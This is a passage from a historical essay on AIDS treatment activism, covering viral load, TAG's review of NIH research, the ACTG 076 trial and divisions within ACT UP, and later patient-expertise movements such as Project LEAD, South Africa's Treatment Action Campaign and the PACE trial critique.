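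In 2015 a large international trial showed that people with HIV do best if they start combination treatment at once. Project Inform had been right to favor early treatment once the drugs were good enough, though it had been wrong about early AZT. Harrington and the physician Charles Carpenter had argued in the Lancet for waiting until the CD4 count fell to 350. Their caution made sense given the drugs' side effects and the danger of resistance, but the trial showed that waiting also did harm.

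### Viral load

By the autumn of 1994, attention had moved from CD4 counts to viral load, the amount of the virus's genetic material in the blood, which new tests could measure. Fauci, once the chief defender of the CD4 count, called viral load "fundamentally" better. It measures the drugs' effect more directly, since they act on the virus and affect CD4 cells only as a result. A rising viral load can also reveal drug resistance while the CD4 count still looks good.

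The new tests helped to explain why AZT had failed on its own. HIV makes hundreds of millions of copies of itself every day in an infected person. Suppose one copy in 100,000 resists a given drug. Among 500 million new copies a day, 5,000 will resist it, and these will soon outnumber the rest. If three drugs each require a different mutation, only one copy in 10¹⁵ will resist all three, and the body would take more than 5,000 years to produce one. In practice, resistance can arise much sooner, because some mutations protect against several drugs and patients miss doses. But the reasoning shows why the virologist David Ho wanted to attack the virus with several strong drugs at once.

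TAG was wary of accepting another marker just because it seemed obvious. In its newsletter, it mocked "frustrated scientists" with "a new toy" and companies with tests to sell. TAG wanted trials large enough to show both whether the new drugs prevented illness and death and whether viral load predicted that benefit. This was the right approach, because validating a marker requires researchers to measure it and the clinical outcome in the same randomised trials, and check that the treatments that improve the marker more also help patients more. The CD4 count had passed this test for ddI but failed it for early AZT and for ddC.

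Viral load proved a better surrogate marker. Protease inhibitors lowered it much further than the older drugs had, and the ritonavir trial showed that one of them also prevented deaths. In 1997 the FDA and its advisers reviewed trials that had recorded both viral load and clinical outcomes, and found that larger and longer-lasting falls in viral load were associated with less illness and fewer deaths. The agency then began to grant full approval to HIV drugs that kept the virus suppressed for about 48 weeks. By then combination treatment had cut AIDS deaths so sharply in rich countries that a trial measuring deaths would have taken longer than ever.

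## Where self-taught expertise reached its limits, 1990 to 1994

In 1990, six years before effective combination treatment, the Treatment and Data Committee updated its research agenda and concluded that AZT, ddI and ddC could at most slow HIV, even in combination. The ACTG was putting most of its effort into large trials of these drugs. The committee listed sixty other compounds that acted against the virus in the test tube, hardly any of which had been tested in people. As the FDA approved drugs faster, the activists found that the worst delays now came earlier, between the laboratory and the first human trial.

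Then the best of the newer drugs failed. Nevirapine and two Merck compounds blocked the same viral enzyme as AZT but belonged to a different chemical family. In trials in late 1991, HIV became resistant to them within days or weeks. Harrington writes in *once we were warriors*, a memoir of the period, that a change to a single amino acid made the virus a hundred times less susceptible to nevirapine. "As far as I'm concerned I'm going to die," Peter Staley told a newspaper.

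Some activists now doubted that trials were worth arguing about at all, since a better trial of a mediocre drug would not save them. Mark Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves of TAG, whose founders left ACT UP in 1992, decided to study the laboratory research instead. At the international AIDS conference in Amsterdam that July, their paper *AIDS Research at the NIH* (Gonsalves and Harrington, 1992) urged activists to learn the whole $800 million NIH programme as well as they knew the ACTG, which was only an eighth of it. It pointed out that the ACTG could never test a cure "unless it's discovered somewhere else first".

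### The immunology they had to learn

Virologists knew a great deal about HIV's genes by then, but nobody could explain how the virus destroyed the immune system. For years after infection the body keeps HIV partly under control while CD4 cells slowly disappear, and then control fails. Scientists had several explanations, and each suggested a different treatment:

| Possible cause of the collapse | Treatment it suggests |
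|---|---|
| The virus kills the cells it infects | Drugs that block the virus |
| The immune system is overactive | Drugs that calm it |
| The immune system attacks its own cells | Drugs for autoimmune disease |
| The immune response to HIV is too weak | A vaccine for people who already have HIV |
| Another microbe speeds up the damage | Drugs against that microbe |

Some of these treatments would work against each other. Jonas Salk was developing a vaccine to strengthen the immune response of infected people, but the vaccine might make them worse if their immune systems were already overactive.

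A reader needed to know a lot of biology to follow the overactivity theory, for example. When a CD4 cell responds to a microbe, proteins called NF-kappa-B switch on genes that the cell needs to multiply. In an infected cell, they also switch on HIV's genes. Certain cytokines, the immune system's signalling proteins, can start this process. An immune response might therefore help the virus copy itself, and a drug that blocked those cytokines might slow the disease. One NIH laboratory had treated an AIDS-like illness in mice with cyclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The mice got sick more slowly or not at all.

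Anthony Fauci's laboratory had also reported that the lymph organs held five to ten times as much virus as the blood. Anyone arguing about surrogate markers needed to know this, because it meant blood tests might give a misleading picture of the infection.

The activists could judge most trial reports by asking the same few questions about controls, numbers and endpoints, but there is no equally short checklist for laboratory work. A drug may act one way in a dish, another in a mouse and a third in a person, and it takes long experience to know which result to trust.

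### Reading 2,625 abstracts

Gonsalves and Harrington read short summaries of 2,625 AIDS awards that NIH made to outside researchers in the 1991 budget year, and of hundreds of projects in NIH's own laboratories. They did not read every AIDS grant NIH had made, as people often say. The material arrived as two boxes of paper and a 750-page list. The boxes and the list came from different databases that did not quite match, so the two men ticked off the entries by hand.

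It was still remarkable, because nobody else had done it. The Institute of Medicine had recently finished its own study of NIH's AIDS programme (National Academy Press, 1991). Its committee chose not to evaluate the research agenda in detail, because that would have required groups of experts from many fields and more time and money than it had.

By carefully reading project abstracts and a list of what each project cost, Gonsalves and Harrington found many gaps and much duplication. Eighteen institutes and centres spent AIDS money with little coordination. They also explained how the gaps arose. A panel of scientists scored each grant proposal from 100, the best, to 500, and NIH funded proposals in order of score until the money ran out. The panels considered only each proposal's merit, not the needs of the whole programme. If few scientists proposed good studies of wasting, the severe weight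 loss that killed many people with AIDS, hardly anyone would study it.

Their main scientific complaint was that NIH studied the virus in the laboratory much more thoroughly than the disease in the body. This criticism was partly familiar. The National Academies' *The AIDS Research Program of the National Institutes of Health* (1991) had found that basic research fell from about 43 per cent of NIH's AIDS spending in 1983 to 31 per cent in 1990. Gonsalves and Harrington went further and asked for a task force on how HIV damages the immune system, a large programme to screen existing compounds for cytokine blockers, and studies of people who had lived with HIV for many years without getting ill. They also wanted NIH to track how long trial participants survived, since nobody yet knew whether AZT, ddI or ddC lengthened life overall.

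The review contains mistakes that an insider would probably have caught. It reverses the names of the notices that NIH uses to invite grant applications and contract bids. It also puts research spending at $105 for every child with AIDS and $1 for every adult. But by the review's own account, the ACTG received about $100 million a year and spent half of it on adults, which is $50 each even if divided among a million infected adults. The $105 and $1 were probably meant as a ratio.

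The activists' scientific priorities had mixed success. The drugs that cut AIDS deaths in 1996 attacked the virus, and scientists developed them from detailed studies of HIV's proteins. The review mentions only in passing an Abbott protease inhibitor that NIH money had helped to develop. It dismisses 3TC as another mediocre relative of AZT, yet 3TC became a standard part of combination treatment, while cytokine blockers did not. The request for studies of long-term survivors turned out better. Harrington credits such research with helping to reveal the proteins HIV uses to enter cells and mutations that protect against the virus, although scientists working on other questions also contributed to those discoveries.

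Professional researchers also guessed wrong. Harrington points out that nevirapine, the great disappointment of 1991, later worked well in a three-drug combination with AZT and ddI. The combination reduced the virus to unmeasurable levels in half of the people who had never taken AZT. The activists' record on the biology was probably no worse than many scientists', but it gave scientists no particular reason to consult them on the subject.

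Gonsalves and Harrington acknowledged that activists' expertise in clinical trials "came out of lived experience" and that most activists "cannot claim the same for basic biomedical research". Someone with AIDS could tell a researcher which trial rules patients would break, but could not learn how NF-kappa-B works from having the disease. The two men hoped to act as "catalysts" for better coordination and to lobby for money.

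Harrington reached a similar limit inside the ACTG, where he sat on two committees. The committee on opportunistic infections had mostly younger researchers who welcomed activists' suggestions, and activist pressure helped get neglected trials started. In 1992 he moved to the committee on drugs against HIV itself, which was more powerful and much harder to influence. That year it approved a saquinavir trial even though Roche had not found the highest tolerable dose, and Harrington could not get the committee to act on the problem. He was right about the dose, so he did not fail for lack of knowledge. Harrington thought that HIV was also harder to treat than most of the infections, and that some researchers still resented ACT UP's earlier attacks. Lawrence Corey of the ACTG had told him after an argument over a failed drug, "We're scientists, not alchemists," a point Harrington later conceded.

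### What Congress did with the review

The proposals that became law were about administration. NIH had an Office of AIDS Research, but its director, Fauci, also ran NIAID and had no power over the money the other institutes received. Staff working for Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman put TAG's plan for a stronger office into a bill to renew NIH, which Kennedy introduced in January 1993. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 103-43* (1993) adopted much of the plan:

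| Recommendation in the 1992 review | The law of June 1993 |
|---|---|
| Let the office move AIDS money between institutes | The office receives all NIH's AIDS money and divides it among the institutes |
| Set priorities and deadlines | The office must write a binding plan with both, review it at least once a year and revise it as appropriate |
| Give AIDS research its own budget line | The office sends its own budget request straight to the president |
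| Raise AIDS spending to $1.6 billion and double NIH's whole budget | No fixed amount, except up to $100 million a year for an emergency fund |

According to Harrington, the institute directors panicked and suggested a one-year study that would have killed the reform. NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, told him they "wanted me to walk the plank". Several scientific societies testified against the bill, but Mathilde Krim and David Ho testified for it, and other AIDS researchers wrote to Congress in support. The office's control of the budget survived a House committee by one vote. The Senate also used the bill to bar immigrants with HIV from the United States.

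Gonsalves and Harrington did not need to be immunologists to make this case well, because budget documents were good evidence that nobody was in charge. Harold Varmus, the Nobel Prize-winning cancer researcher who succeeded Healy, had opposed the reform, but Harrington says Varmus found the AIDS programme poorly coordinated when he arrived.

The law left the choice of individual projects to the institutes, and scientists took over judging the research. In 1995 NIH's advisers appointed a panel of more than 100 outside experts, including Nobel laureates and representatives of people with HIV. When the government announced the panel's report in 1996, it called the report the first comprehensive review of AIDS research at NIH (ScienceBlog, 1996). Gonsalves and Harrington had reviewed the same programme four years earlier, but they had worked from summaries. By 1996 NIH was spending $1.4 billion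 a year on AIDS.

In 1993 Gonsalves changed his method, flying around the country to interview thirty leading researchers for a second report, on basic research. Donations of $125,000 let him and Harrington work full-time. Talking to scientists was a sensible way to learn what abstracts leave out, but it also made him more dependent on their opinions.

The activists who supported the office could not control which priorities it set. Gonsalves and Harrington had wanted a strong office mainly to increase basic research. In October 2026, the office released a plan for HIV research up to 2030. According to Collins (2026), in *New US HIV research plan*, the plan moves away from basic and clinical science towards getting existing treatments to more people.

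### ACTG 076

Activists could also be wrong about clinical trials, the subject they knew best. The CDC estimated that women with HIV passed it to their babies in one of every three or four births. Since 1988, NIAID's researchers had been planning a placebo-controlled trial, ACTG 076, to test whether AZT could reduce this risk.

At an ACTG meeting, members of ACT UP/New York's Women's Caucus denounced the planned trial as "bad science" and "unethical". One of their objections was that researchers seemed to care more about fetuses than about women. Trials had excluded women for years in case they became pregnant, and now researchers wanted to enroll pregnant women to treat their babies. Several African-American women who were helping run the study denounced the protesters in return. Most of the protesters were white, and some Black and Latino representatives at the meeting called ACT UP racist.

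Like the protesters, the FDA's advisers doubted the science. Pink Sheet's *AZT PERINATAL HIV INDICATION PHASE III PROTOCOL* reports that in September 1990 they declined to recommend the trial. At that point the researchers planned to enrol 631 women and begin treatment at 36 weeks of pregnancy or later. They hoped to cut transmission from 30 to 20 per cent. Eight of the nine advisers present thought the animal data were inadequate to show that AZT was safe or could prevent transmission. They asked for a pilot study and earlier treatment. One wanted researchers to follow the children for years, in case AZT had affected their brain development.

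The trial that went ahead had a different design. According to *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1 with zidovudine* (1994), women joined between 14 and 34 weeks of pregnancy. They had to have more than 200 CD4 cells and to have taken no HIV drugs during the pregnancy. The trial was double-blind, and the researchers randomly assigned the women to AZT or a placebo. Women in the AZT group took it five times a day, then received it by drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The researchers had enrolled 477 women when they first analysed the results in December 1993:

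| | AZT | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Births where the baby's HIV status was known | 180 | 183 |
| Babies with HIV | 13 | 40 |
| Estimated share with HIV at 18 months | 8.3% | 25.5% |

AZT had cut the risk by about two thirds, preventing one infection for roughly every six pregnancies treated. About 70 women in each group would have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large, whereas detecting the original goal of a fall from 30 to 20 per cent required about 290. The researchers stopped the trial early because, as Public Citizen later put it, continuing to withhold AZT from the placebo group would have been unethical.

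This result settled the dispute over whether the trial could produce a useful answer. The trial was good science, at least in its final form, and a campaign that stopped it would have left many more babies with HIV. But the result does not vindicate the version that the FDA's advisers rejected, because women in the final trial took AZT for 11 weeks on average, which the original plan would not have allowed.

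The result also cannot settle whether the placebo was fair. If the 183 babies in the placebo group had done as well as those in the AZT group, about 13 would have had HIV instead of 40, or about 27 fewer. In hindsight, records of earlier births would have been enough to show that AZT worked, because the treated group's infection rate of 8.3 per cent is far below any estimate of the untreated rate. But nobody knew in advance that AZT would work so well. If 20 per cent of the treated babies had been infected, researchers could not have told from old records whether the drug had helped, since the CDC's estimate of the untreated rate ranged from 25 to 33 per cent.

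The trial did not answer the complaint about priorities at all. The researchers judged AZT by whether babies had HIV, so the main result does not show whether the treatment was good for their mothers. The Concorde trial had just shown that early AZT gave healthy adults no lasting benefit and left some with resistant virus. A woman might reasonably accept a short course for her baby's sake, but doctors owed her a clear explanation that this was different from taking it for her own health.

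Long-term safety was also unresolved. Out of every 100 babies exposed to AZT, about 8 had HIV anyway and 17 avoided it because of the drug. The other 75 would have been uninfected without treatment, so any late side effect would mostly affect children who had not benefited from the drug. The researchers saw little short-term harm. Babies in the AZT group had lower haemoglobin at birth, but the difference had disappeared by 12 weeks. The trial followed infants for 18 months, so it could not rule out problems at school age.

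The result also created a new conflict. POZ's *Expecting the Worst* describes how the trial helped revive proposals for compulsory HIV testing of pregnant women or newborns. Legislators now had a strong medical reason to find infected mothers, and the Women's Caucus had feared that babies' interests would be put ahead of their mothers' in this way. *Pregnant Women, HIV, and Clinical Research to Prevent Perinatal Transmission* (Rodriguez, 2022) explains that the treatment was too expensive for the countries where most infected babies were born. The United States paid for trials of cheaper treatments in those countries, and Public Citizen attacked the trials that used placebos.

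ACT UP made a plainer error when it alleged that the ACTG had given children with AIDS no treatment at all. *ACTG Highlights*, a rebuttal from about 1990, pointed out that ACTG trials had led the FDA to approve AZT for children as young as three months. It also listed the trials planned for children, including the test of AZT in pregnancy.

### "Lay experts" and "lay lay" activists

The people who argued over ACTG 076 had met through the Community Constituency Group, which NIAID set up to advise the ACTG. Its 22 members included gay men, women, people with haemophilia, parents of infected children, and Black, Latino and Asian Americans. For many activists of colour, the group was the first chance to give government scientists their views, and they wanted to discuss health care as well as trials. Established treatment activists thought the group should discuss only the ACTG's work, and told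 newcomers to "get up to speed".

David Barr recalled that a new member might know a lot about living with AIDS but never have seen a clinical trial, yet would be sitting beside Harrington and Martin Delaney. By 1990 a beginner had far more to learn than Jim Eigo had in 1987, including several families of drugs and some immunology, and the people who could teach these subjects were busy in meetings.

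The same thing was happening within ACT UP. One member described Treatment and Data Committee meetings at about this time in which a few leaders threw acronyms at one another and complained of overwork, while a "mostly silent majority of 20 or 30" sat at the back. Gilbert Elbaz, the sociologist who had surveyed ACT UP's New York members, called the two groups "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. The movement had set out to reduce the distance between scientists and patients, but a similar distance now separated some activists from others.

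Self-taught expertise among activists followed existing divisions of gender, race and class. Michelle Roland, one of the few women prominent in treatment activism in San Francisco, asked who grew up believing they could be scientists, and answered, "Smart white men." Moisés Agosto, who had moved to New York from Puerto Rico, found that many people in minority communities saw treatment activism as something for well-off white gay men. He translated treatment information into Spanish to show that treatment activism mattered to others too.

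Excluding people also meant losing their knowledge. Jonathan Wadleigh, who had haemophilia, joined ACT UP/Boston in the late 1980s and was often the only straight person in the room. He noticed that trial plans routinely excluded anyone with raised liver enzymes. People with haemophilia often have them, as do people who inject drugs, so the rule kept many people in both groups out of trials. Wadleigh considered his fight against it one of his most important contributions. Practical knowledge like his had first made activists useful to researchers, but the leading activists did not have all of it.

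Access to officials divided people further. In December 1990, after a tense government conference on women and HIV, three members of the Women's Caucus ran into Treatment and Data members in a hotel lobby. The men were on their way to a social event with the officials the women had just been fighting. Some women in ACT UP later proposed a six-month halt to private meetings with the government. Harrington could not understand why anyone would give up access to officials just after winning it. But people whom officials rarely invited had less to lose from a halt, and some reason to think the men were negotiating for everyone without asking them.

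Advocates of alternative treatments lost their place too. Jason Heyman, a San Francisco activist, tried to raise the subject at a meeting of the community group and recalled a prominent activist telling him to leave the room. "They were a wall," he said of the treatment activists who now stood between people like him and the establishment. ACTG investigators had once warned that activists would waste meetings promoting unproven remedies such as peptide T, but activists were now excluding the people who promoted them.

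The treatment activists had a reasonable case here, because a committee that designs trials cannot give equal time to every remedy. They had also learned from Compound Q how easily hope can be mistaken for evidence. But they could have asked Heyman what evidence he had and what trial would test his claim. Statisticians had treated the activists that way in 1989, when many of the activists' ideas were wrong.

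### Schulman's objection

Sarah Schulman, a novelist who belonged to ACT UP, thinks historians have made the same narrow choice. In 2001 she and the filmmaker Jim Hubbard began recording interviews with surviving members, which she used for *Let the Record Show*, her history of the New York group. "Everything that ACT UP did was ignored except for treatment activism," she told Maia Szalavitz in *What the Incredible Achievements of ACT UP Can Teach Activists Today*. She blames an American taste for white male heroes. In The Forward's *ACT UP changed AIDS activism*, she objects to the story that "five white people" made everything happen and says it misleads today's activists about how movements win.

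Schulman cites ACT UP members who ran illegal needle exchanges in New York until the government allowed them, and others who started housing programmes for homeless people with AIDS. A member whom The Forward names as Karen Timour joined hoping to make friends, volunteered to work on insurance, and led a five-year postal campaign against private insurers who refused people with HIV. Schulman credits the campaign with making hundreds of thousands of people eligible for insurance.

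Women also campaigned for four years to change the official definition of AIDS, which left out illnesses that only women get. The CDC had said it lacked data linking those illnesses to HIV, but researchers had excluded many women from the studies that could have supplied the data and had not given pelvic examinations to the women who took part. The campaigners had to understand and explain this circular problem, so activists outside the Treatment and Data Committee were making technical arguments too. When the CDC changed the definition, more women could claim benefits and enter trials.

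Drug research deserves a large place in histories because drugs kept people alive, which is also why so many activists with HIV chose to work on it. Szalavitz says in the interview that treatment for opportunistic infections helped many people survive until effective HIV drugs arrived. Combination treatment then cut deaths far more than any change in housing or insurance could have done alone.

A drug can save only people who can get it, and needle exchange can keep people from needing it. Schulman told Szalavitz that every woman with HIV who belonged to ACT UP has died, while many of the men survived. She attributes the difference to women's later diagnosis, poverty, and exclusion from benefits and trials. This is one member's account of a small group, but it is consistent with the women's campaigns at the time.

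Schulman is less reliable on the drugs themselves. She also told Szalavitz that documents obtained by Joseph Sonnabend show that the 1986 AZT trial was corrupt and that the drug did not work. Faults in that trial would not account for the benefits researchers found in later trials, including ACTG 019 and ACTG 076.

The ACT UP Oral History Project gives some idea of how members divided their attention. It lists 53 interviews under the Treatment and Data Committee, 44 under women and AIDS, 23 under needle exchange, and only two under insurance.

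## Later patient movements and theories of lay expertise, 1995 to 2026

Later patient groups took up the idea of ACT UP's treatment activists that people with a disease can learn its science. Breast cancer advocates built a five-day course around this idea, South Africans with HIV taught the science of the disease in township clinics, and people with chronic fatigue syndrome used what they had learned to critique a £5 million trial in detail. Other people studied just as hard but wrongly concluded that HIV was harmless or that a vaccine caused autism.

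### Interactional and contributory expertise

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have the best-known theory of what such people learn. It grew partly out of the time Collins spent with gravitational wave physicists from the mid-1990s. He was not a physicist, but within a few years he was having technical conversations with them. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect the waves. Collins maintained that a 40-metre prototype had not taught Barish enough about noise to justify building machines four kilometres long. Barish answered that the prototype was already about as precise as LIGO needed, and that the extra length would supply the rest. Collins could understand this answer and see why it was a strong one, but he could not have built either machine.

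He called his ability interactional expertise. Collins and Evans (2002) define it in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* as enough expertise "to interact interestingly" with specialists and analyse their work. Contributory expertise is enough to add to the science itself. They think people acquire interactional expertise through long immersion in specialists' talk, because textbooks and papers leave out much of what specialists take for granted. They also suspect that it decays in anyone who loses touch with those specialists.

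Collins and Evans tested the idea with an "imitation game". A physicist asked hidden respondents technical questions and tried to tell from the answers who was a real gravitational wave physicist. Collins passed, while Evans, who knew a lot about the subject but had not spent time with the physicists, failed.

A person can also have contributory expertise without interactional expertise. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and government scientists told the sheep farmers there what to do. Unlike the scientists, the farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, but they could not explain it in the scientists' terms, and the scientists ignored them. Collins and Evans reject the term "lay expertise", since a layman is by definition not an expert, and call the farmers experts without certificates.

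They also separate expertise from having a stake in the outcome. If London financiers had bought the farms the day before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have owned the sheep, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge. By the same reasoning, having AIDS gave people a strong claim to be heard about AIDS trials but did not make them right.

General education does not replace specialist knowledge either. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask of the type used to carry spent nuclear fuel, and television viewers saw the flask survive. Experts from Greenpeace pointed out that the board had taken the wheels off the flask's wagon and removed the track beyond it, and that either could have made the crash worse if left in place. Collins later showed the film to university audiences and asked them to criticise the test, but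 they never noticed the missing wheels or track.

### Where the AIDS activists belong

In 2002 Collins and Evans used the San Francisco AIDS activists as an example of uncertified people who entered the core of a science, and said the activists did so only after learning its language. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) put the activists in a narrower category, "full cultural merger", in which outsiders in effect receive a scientific upbringing and join the scientists. They consider such mergers very rare.

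The history does not quite fit either version. Jim Eigo and Mark Harrington were meeting researchers before they knew the science well, and became fluent partly through those meetings. Collins and colleagues also write that the activists succeeded by proposing workable trial plans "in place of the double-blind tests". But double-blind tests survived, and statisticians already held the activists' best ideas about entry criteria and the use of other medicines.

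Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, object to the imitation game. They think the AIDS activists would probably have failed it, because the activists openly criticized the medical establishment and did not talk like people with academic training. Yet the activists changed how researchers ran trials. Collins already had a doctorate and a university post, which made it easier for him to sound like a physicist. If scientists listen only to outsiders who could pass for scientists, they will miss the ones most likely to question their assumptions. Plaisance and Kennedy would keep the older test of whether someone can interact interestingly with specialists.

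The philosophers Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, criticize Collins for putting activists in the same category as sociologists, critics and journalists. A sociologist learns physics to describe physicists, whereas activists learn trial design to change trials. If activists succeed, they have contributed to the field, even though their category is not supposed to allow it.

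Classifying the activists' expertise subject by subject resolves much of this disagreement. They had contributory expertise in what patients would tolerate, much as the farmers did in sheep, even before they could read a journal article. In trial design they started with interactional expertise, and a few developed contributory expertise, as Spencer Cox did when he wrote the plan for the ritonavir trial. In virology and immunology they could follow an argument and ask a good question, but even Harrington and Gregg Gonsalves seldom went further.

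Because full mergers are rare and few patients have the time to become fluent in a science, Collins and colleagues want scientists to take on the work of learning what patients know. This would have been enough in Cumbria, where the scientists needed only basic facts about sheep. But it depends on scientists wanting to learn, and many AIDS researchers had known of patients' complaints for years without learning much from them.

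A reviewer in American Scientist objected that Collins and Evans's "interactional expertise" may help someone understand a dispute between experts but does not settle which side a juror, a voter or a patient should believe.

### Breast cancer advocates

Kay Dickersin, later a professor at Johns Hopkins, learned she had breast cancer in 1986. The support group she found in Baltimore was largely about make-up and wigs, according to The Cancer Letter's *How NBCC started Project LEAD to teach science to breast cancer patients*. She went on to help the National Breast Cancer Coalition, an alliance of advocacy groups, teach its board some science, and in 1995 those sessions grew into a course called Project LEAD.

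*Development and implementation of a science training course for breast cancer activists* (2001) describes a five-day course that ran four times a year in different American cities. Students now prepare for a month, then analyse case studies in groups led by scientists and earlier graduates. The National Breast Cancer Coalition added an advanced course on clinical trials in 2001. The training is far more orderly than the education AIDS activists had, and it reaches many more people. The coalition counts more than 2,500 graduates from 35 countries and is due to run the course again in 2027.

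The course's aim is also more modest. Dickersin said that students "didn't need to become mini-scientists", but had to be able to hold their own when an expert tried to overwhelm them. Graduates review research proposals for the Defense Department's breast cancer programme, help to plan trials and sit on the boards that monitor trial safety. ACT UP had to protest at NIH to get roles like these, but they were already open to the breast cancer advocates, who could use a week's teaching immediately.

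It is hard to say whether the teaching makes them better at these jobs. Students reported that they had gained knowledge, skills and confidence, but nobody compared them with similar advocates who had not taken the course. People who enjoy a course tend to rate it well, and they can gain confidence without becoming more competent. *Engaging Patient Advocates to Reduce Breast Cancer Disparities*, an evaluation of a newer course for women of colour, could also analyse only 107 of the 170 students who enrolled. If 80 per cent of those 107 had improved and none of the others had, only about 50 per cent of all the students would have improved. A better evaluation would randomly assign applicants to this year's course or next year's, and have both groups criticise the same flawed trial plan after the first group had taken the course but before the second had.

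### The Treatment Action Campaign and President Mbeki

Zackie Achmat, a South African gay rights activist with HIV, founded the Treatment Action Campaign with a small group of colleagues in December 1998. They borrowed much from ACT UP, including its practice of teaching members the science, but most of the campaign's members were poor black women, many of whom had not finished school. The campaign called its teaching "treatment literacy". Trainers, often people with HIV themselves, went into clinics and community halls to explain what the virus does to CD4 cells, how the drugs work, what side effects to expect and why missed doses lead to drug resistance.

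This education was shallower than Harrington's and was meant to help patients stay on treatment, since a patient who understands resistance has a reason to keep taking pills that make her feel sick. In 2001 the head of the US government's aid agency argued against sending HIV drugs to Africa, partly on the grounds that many Africans did not use clocks and so could not take them on time. That year Médecins Sans Frontières began treating people in Khayelitsha, a township near Cape Town where the campaign was active. Among the first 287 adults, about 70 per cent still had the virus suppressed after two years, a good result even by the standards of rich countries. This showed that the argument about clocks was wrong, but without a comparison group, nobody can say how much the teaching contributed.

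The campaign also used science in court. A trial in Uganda had compared a single dose of nevirapine for mother and baby with a short course of AZT. After about 15 weeks, 13 per cent of the babies in the nevirapine group had HIV, against 25 per cent in the AZT group. The South African government offered nevirapine at only a few pilot sites. In July 2002 the Constitutional Court agreed with the campaign that the state had to make the drug available wherever doctors judged it appropriate.

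Their main opponent, President Thabo Mbeki, had also taught himself. In 1999 he told parliament that AZT was dangerously toxic and urged its members to read about it on the internet. He had found a real literature there, written partly by people with scientific credentials. But Collins and colleagues point out that scientists who rejected the drugs could no longer publish their views in regular journals, and someone reading at home could not easily know this. They think Mbeki's mistake was more social than scientific, because he misjudged where the relevant experts were.

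Mbeki did have contact with those experts. In 2000 he appointed an advisory panel that included both AIDS researchers and people who denied that HIV causes AIDS. They failed to agree and produced two sets of recommendations. Based on what neighbouring countries had achieved, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard later estimated that the delay in providing HIV drugs had caused more than 330,000 deaths by 2005, and that 35,000 babies had been born with HIV infections that drugs could have prevented.

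### The PACE trial's data

Chronic fatigue syndrome, also called ME/CFS, leaves people exhausted for years, and many find that exertion makes them worse. It has no agreed cause and no laboratory test. The PACE trial randomly assigned 641 British patients to specialist medical care alone or to the same care plus one of cognitive behavioural therapy, graded exercise (a programme of steadily increasing activity) or pacing, in which patients stay within the limits of their energy. In 2013 the investigators reported that 22 per cent of people given either cognitive behavioural therapy or graded exercise had recovered, compared with 7 per cent on medical care alone.

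Patients who had read the trial's published plan noticed that it defined recovery differently. The investigators had since loosened all four requirements. For example, the plan required a physical function score of at least 85 out of 100, but the investigators lowered this to 60 in the 2013 paper. Since people could enter the trial with a score of 65, someone could get slightly worse and still meet this part of the definition.

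The investigators took the figure of 60 from a survey of the general population, in which the average score was 84 and the standard deviation 24. They subtracted the standard deviation from the average to get the bottom of the normal range. This is reasonable if scores form a bell curve, but most people score near the top and a minority, mainly old or ill, score far lower. Suppose 80 people in every 100 are healthy and score 95, and the other 20 score 40. The average is 84 and the standard deviation 22, so the method puts the bottom of the normal range at 62, which is 33 points below every healthy person's score.

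In 2014 Alem Matthees, an Australian patient, asked for the trial's anonymised data under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. Queen Mary University of London refused and spent more than £200,000 on lawyers, but in 2016 a tribunal ordered it to release them. Matthees and other patients, among them Tom Kindlon in Ireland, worked out the recovery rates under the original plan with help from professional statisticians. They published a fuller version in 2017 with Carolyn Wilshire, a psychologist in New Zealand:

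| Added to medical care | Recovered, 2013 definition | Recovered, original definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 22% | 7% |
| Graded exercise | 22% | 4% |
| Pacing | 8% | 2% |
| Nothing | 7% | 3% |

On the 2013 figures, either of the first two therapies produced one extra recovery for about every seven people treated. Under the original definition, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. They could still have been real, because PACE had about 160 people in each group, and a trial would need about 460 to reliably detect a difference between recovery rates of 3 and 7 per cent. But the claim that more than a fifth of patients recovered depended on the new definition.

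The investigators answered that recovery has no agreed meaning, that they had made the changes before analysing the results, and that a threshold of 85 would have put about half of the working-age population outside the normal range. On this last point they confused the mean with the median. They had a better argument on improvement, a lower standard than recovery. By the plan's definition, about 20 per cent of people given either therapy improved, compared with 10 per cent of those given medical care alone. Wilshire and the patients replied that this difference was no longer significant after the plan's correction for multiple comparisons, and that patients who know which treatment they are getting may rate themselves more generously.

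In 2021 NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the NHS in England, stopped recommending graded exercise for chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). Patients were not solely responsible for the change, because NICE's reviewers had their own objections to the evidence. In 2023 a large group of researchers, including some who had worked on the PACE trial, accused NICE of misreading the trials.

The patients had learned their statistics mostly in online forums, where anyone could challenge a bad argument. Some moved from criticism to research. Andy Devereux-Cooke, a patient who co-founded one of the forums, helped to run DecodeME, a genetic study led from the University of Edinburgh. In August 2025, DecodeME reported eight regions of the genome that differed between 15,579 people with ME/CFS and a much larger comparison group.

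### Long COVID

People who stayed ill after COVID-19 organised more quickly. They named the condition themselves in the spring of 2020, when official advice was still that mild cases lasted about two weeks. Members of an online support group formed what became the Patient-Led Research Collaborative and published their first survey, of 640 people, that May. A larger survey in 2021 covered 3,762 people in 56 countries and recorded about 200 symptoms, many of which doctors had not associated with the virus.

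The group's founders had experience in data analysis, design research and public policy, and they worked with a neuroscientist who was also ill. They were mostly applying research skills they already had to a new disease, rather than learning a science as beginners. They also had very little to catch up on, because in April 2020 no one had more than a few months' experience of the illness, and the patients had as much as anyone.

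Their method suited the question because a survey of people in support groups can show that a symptom exists and that doctors are missing it. Such a survey can't show how common the symptom is, since people who recovered have little reason to join a group, and without a comparison group it can't show that the virus caused the symptom.

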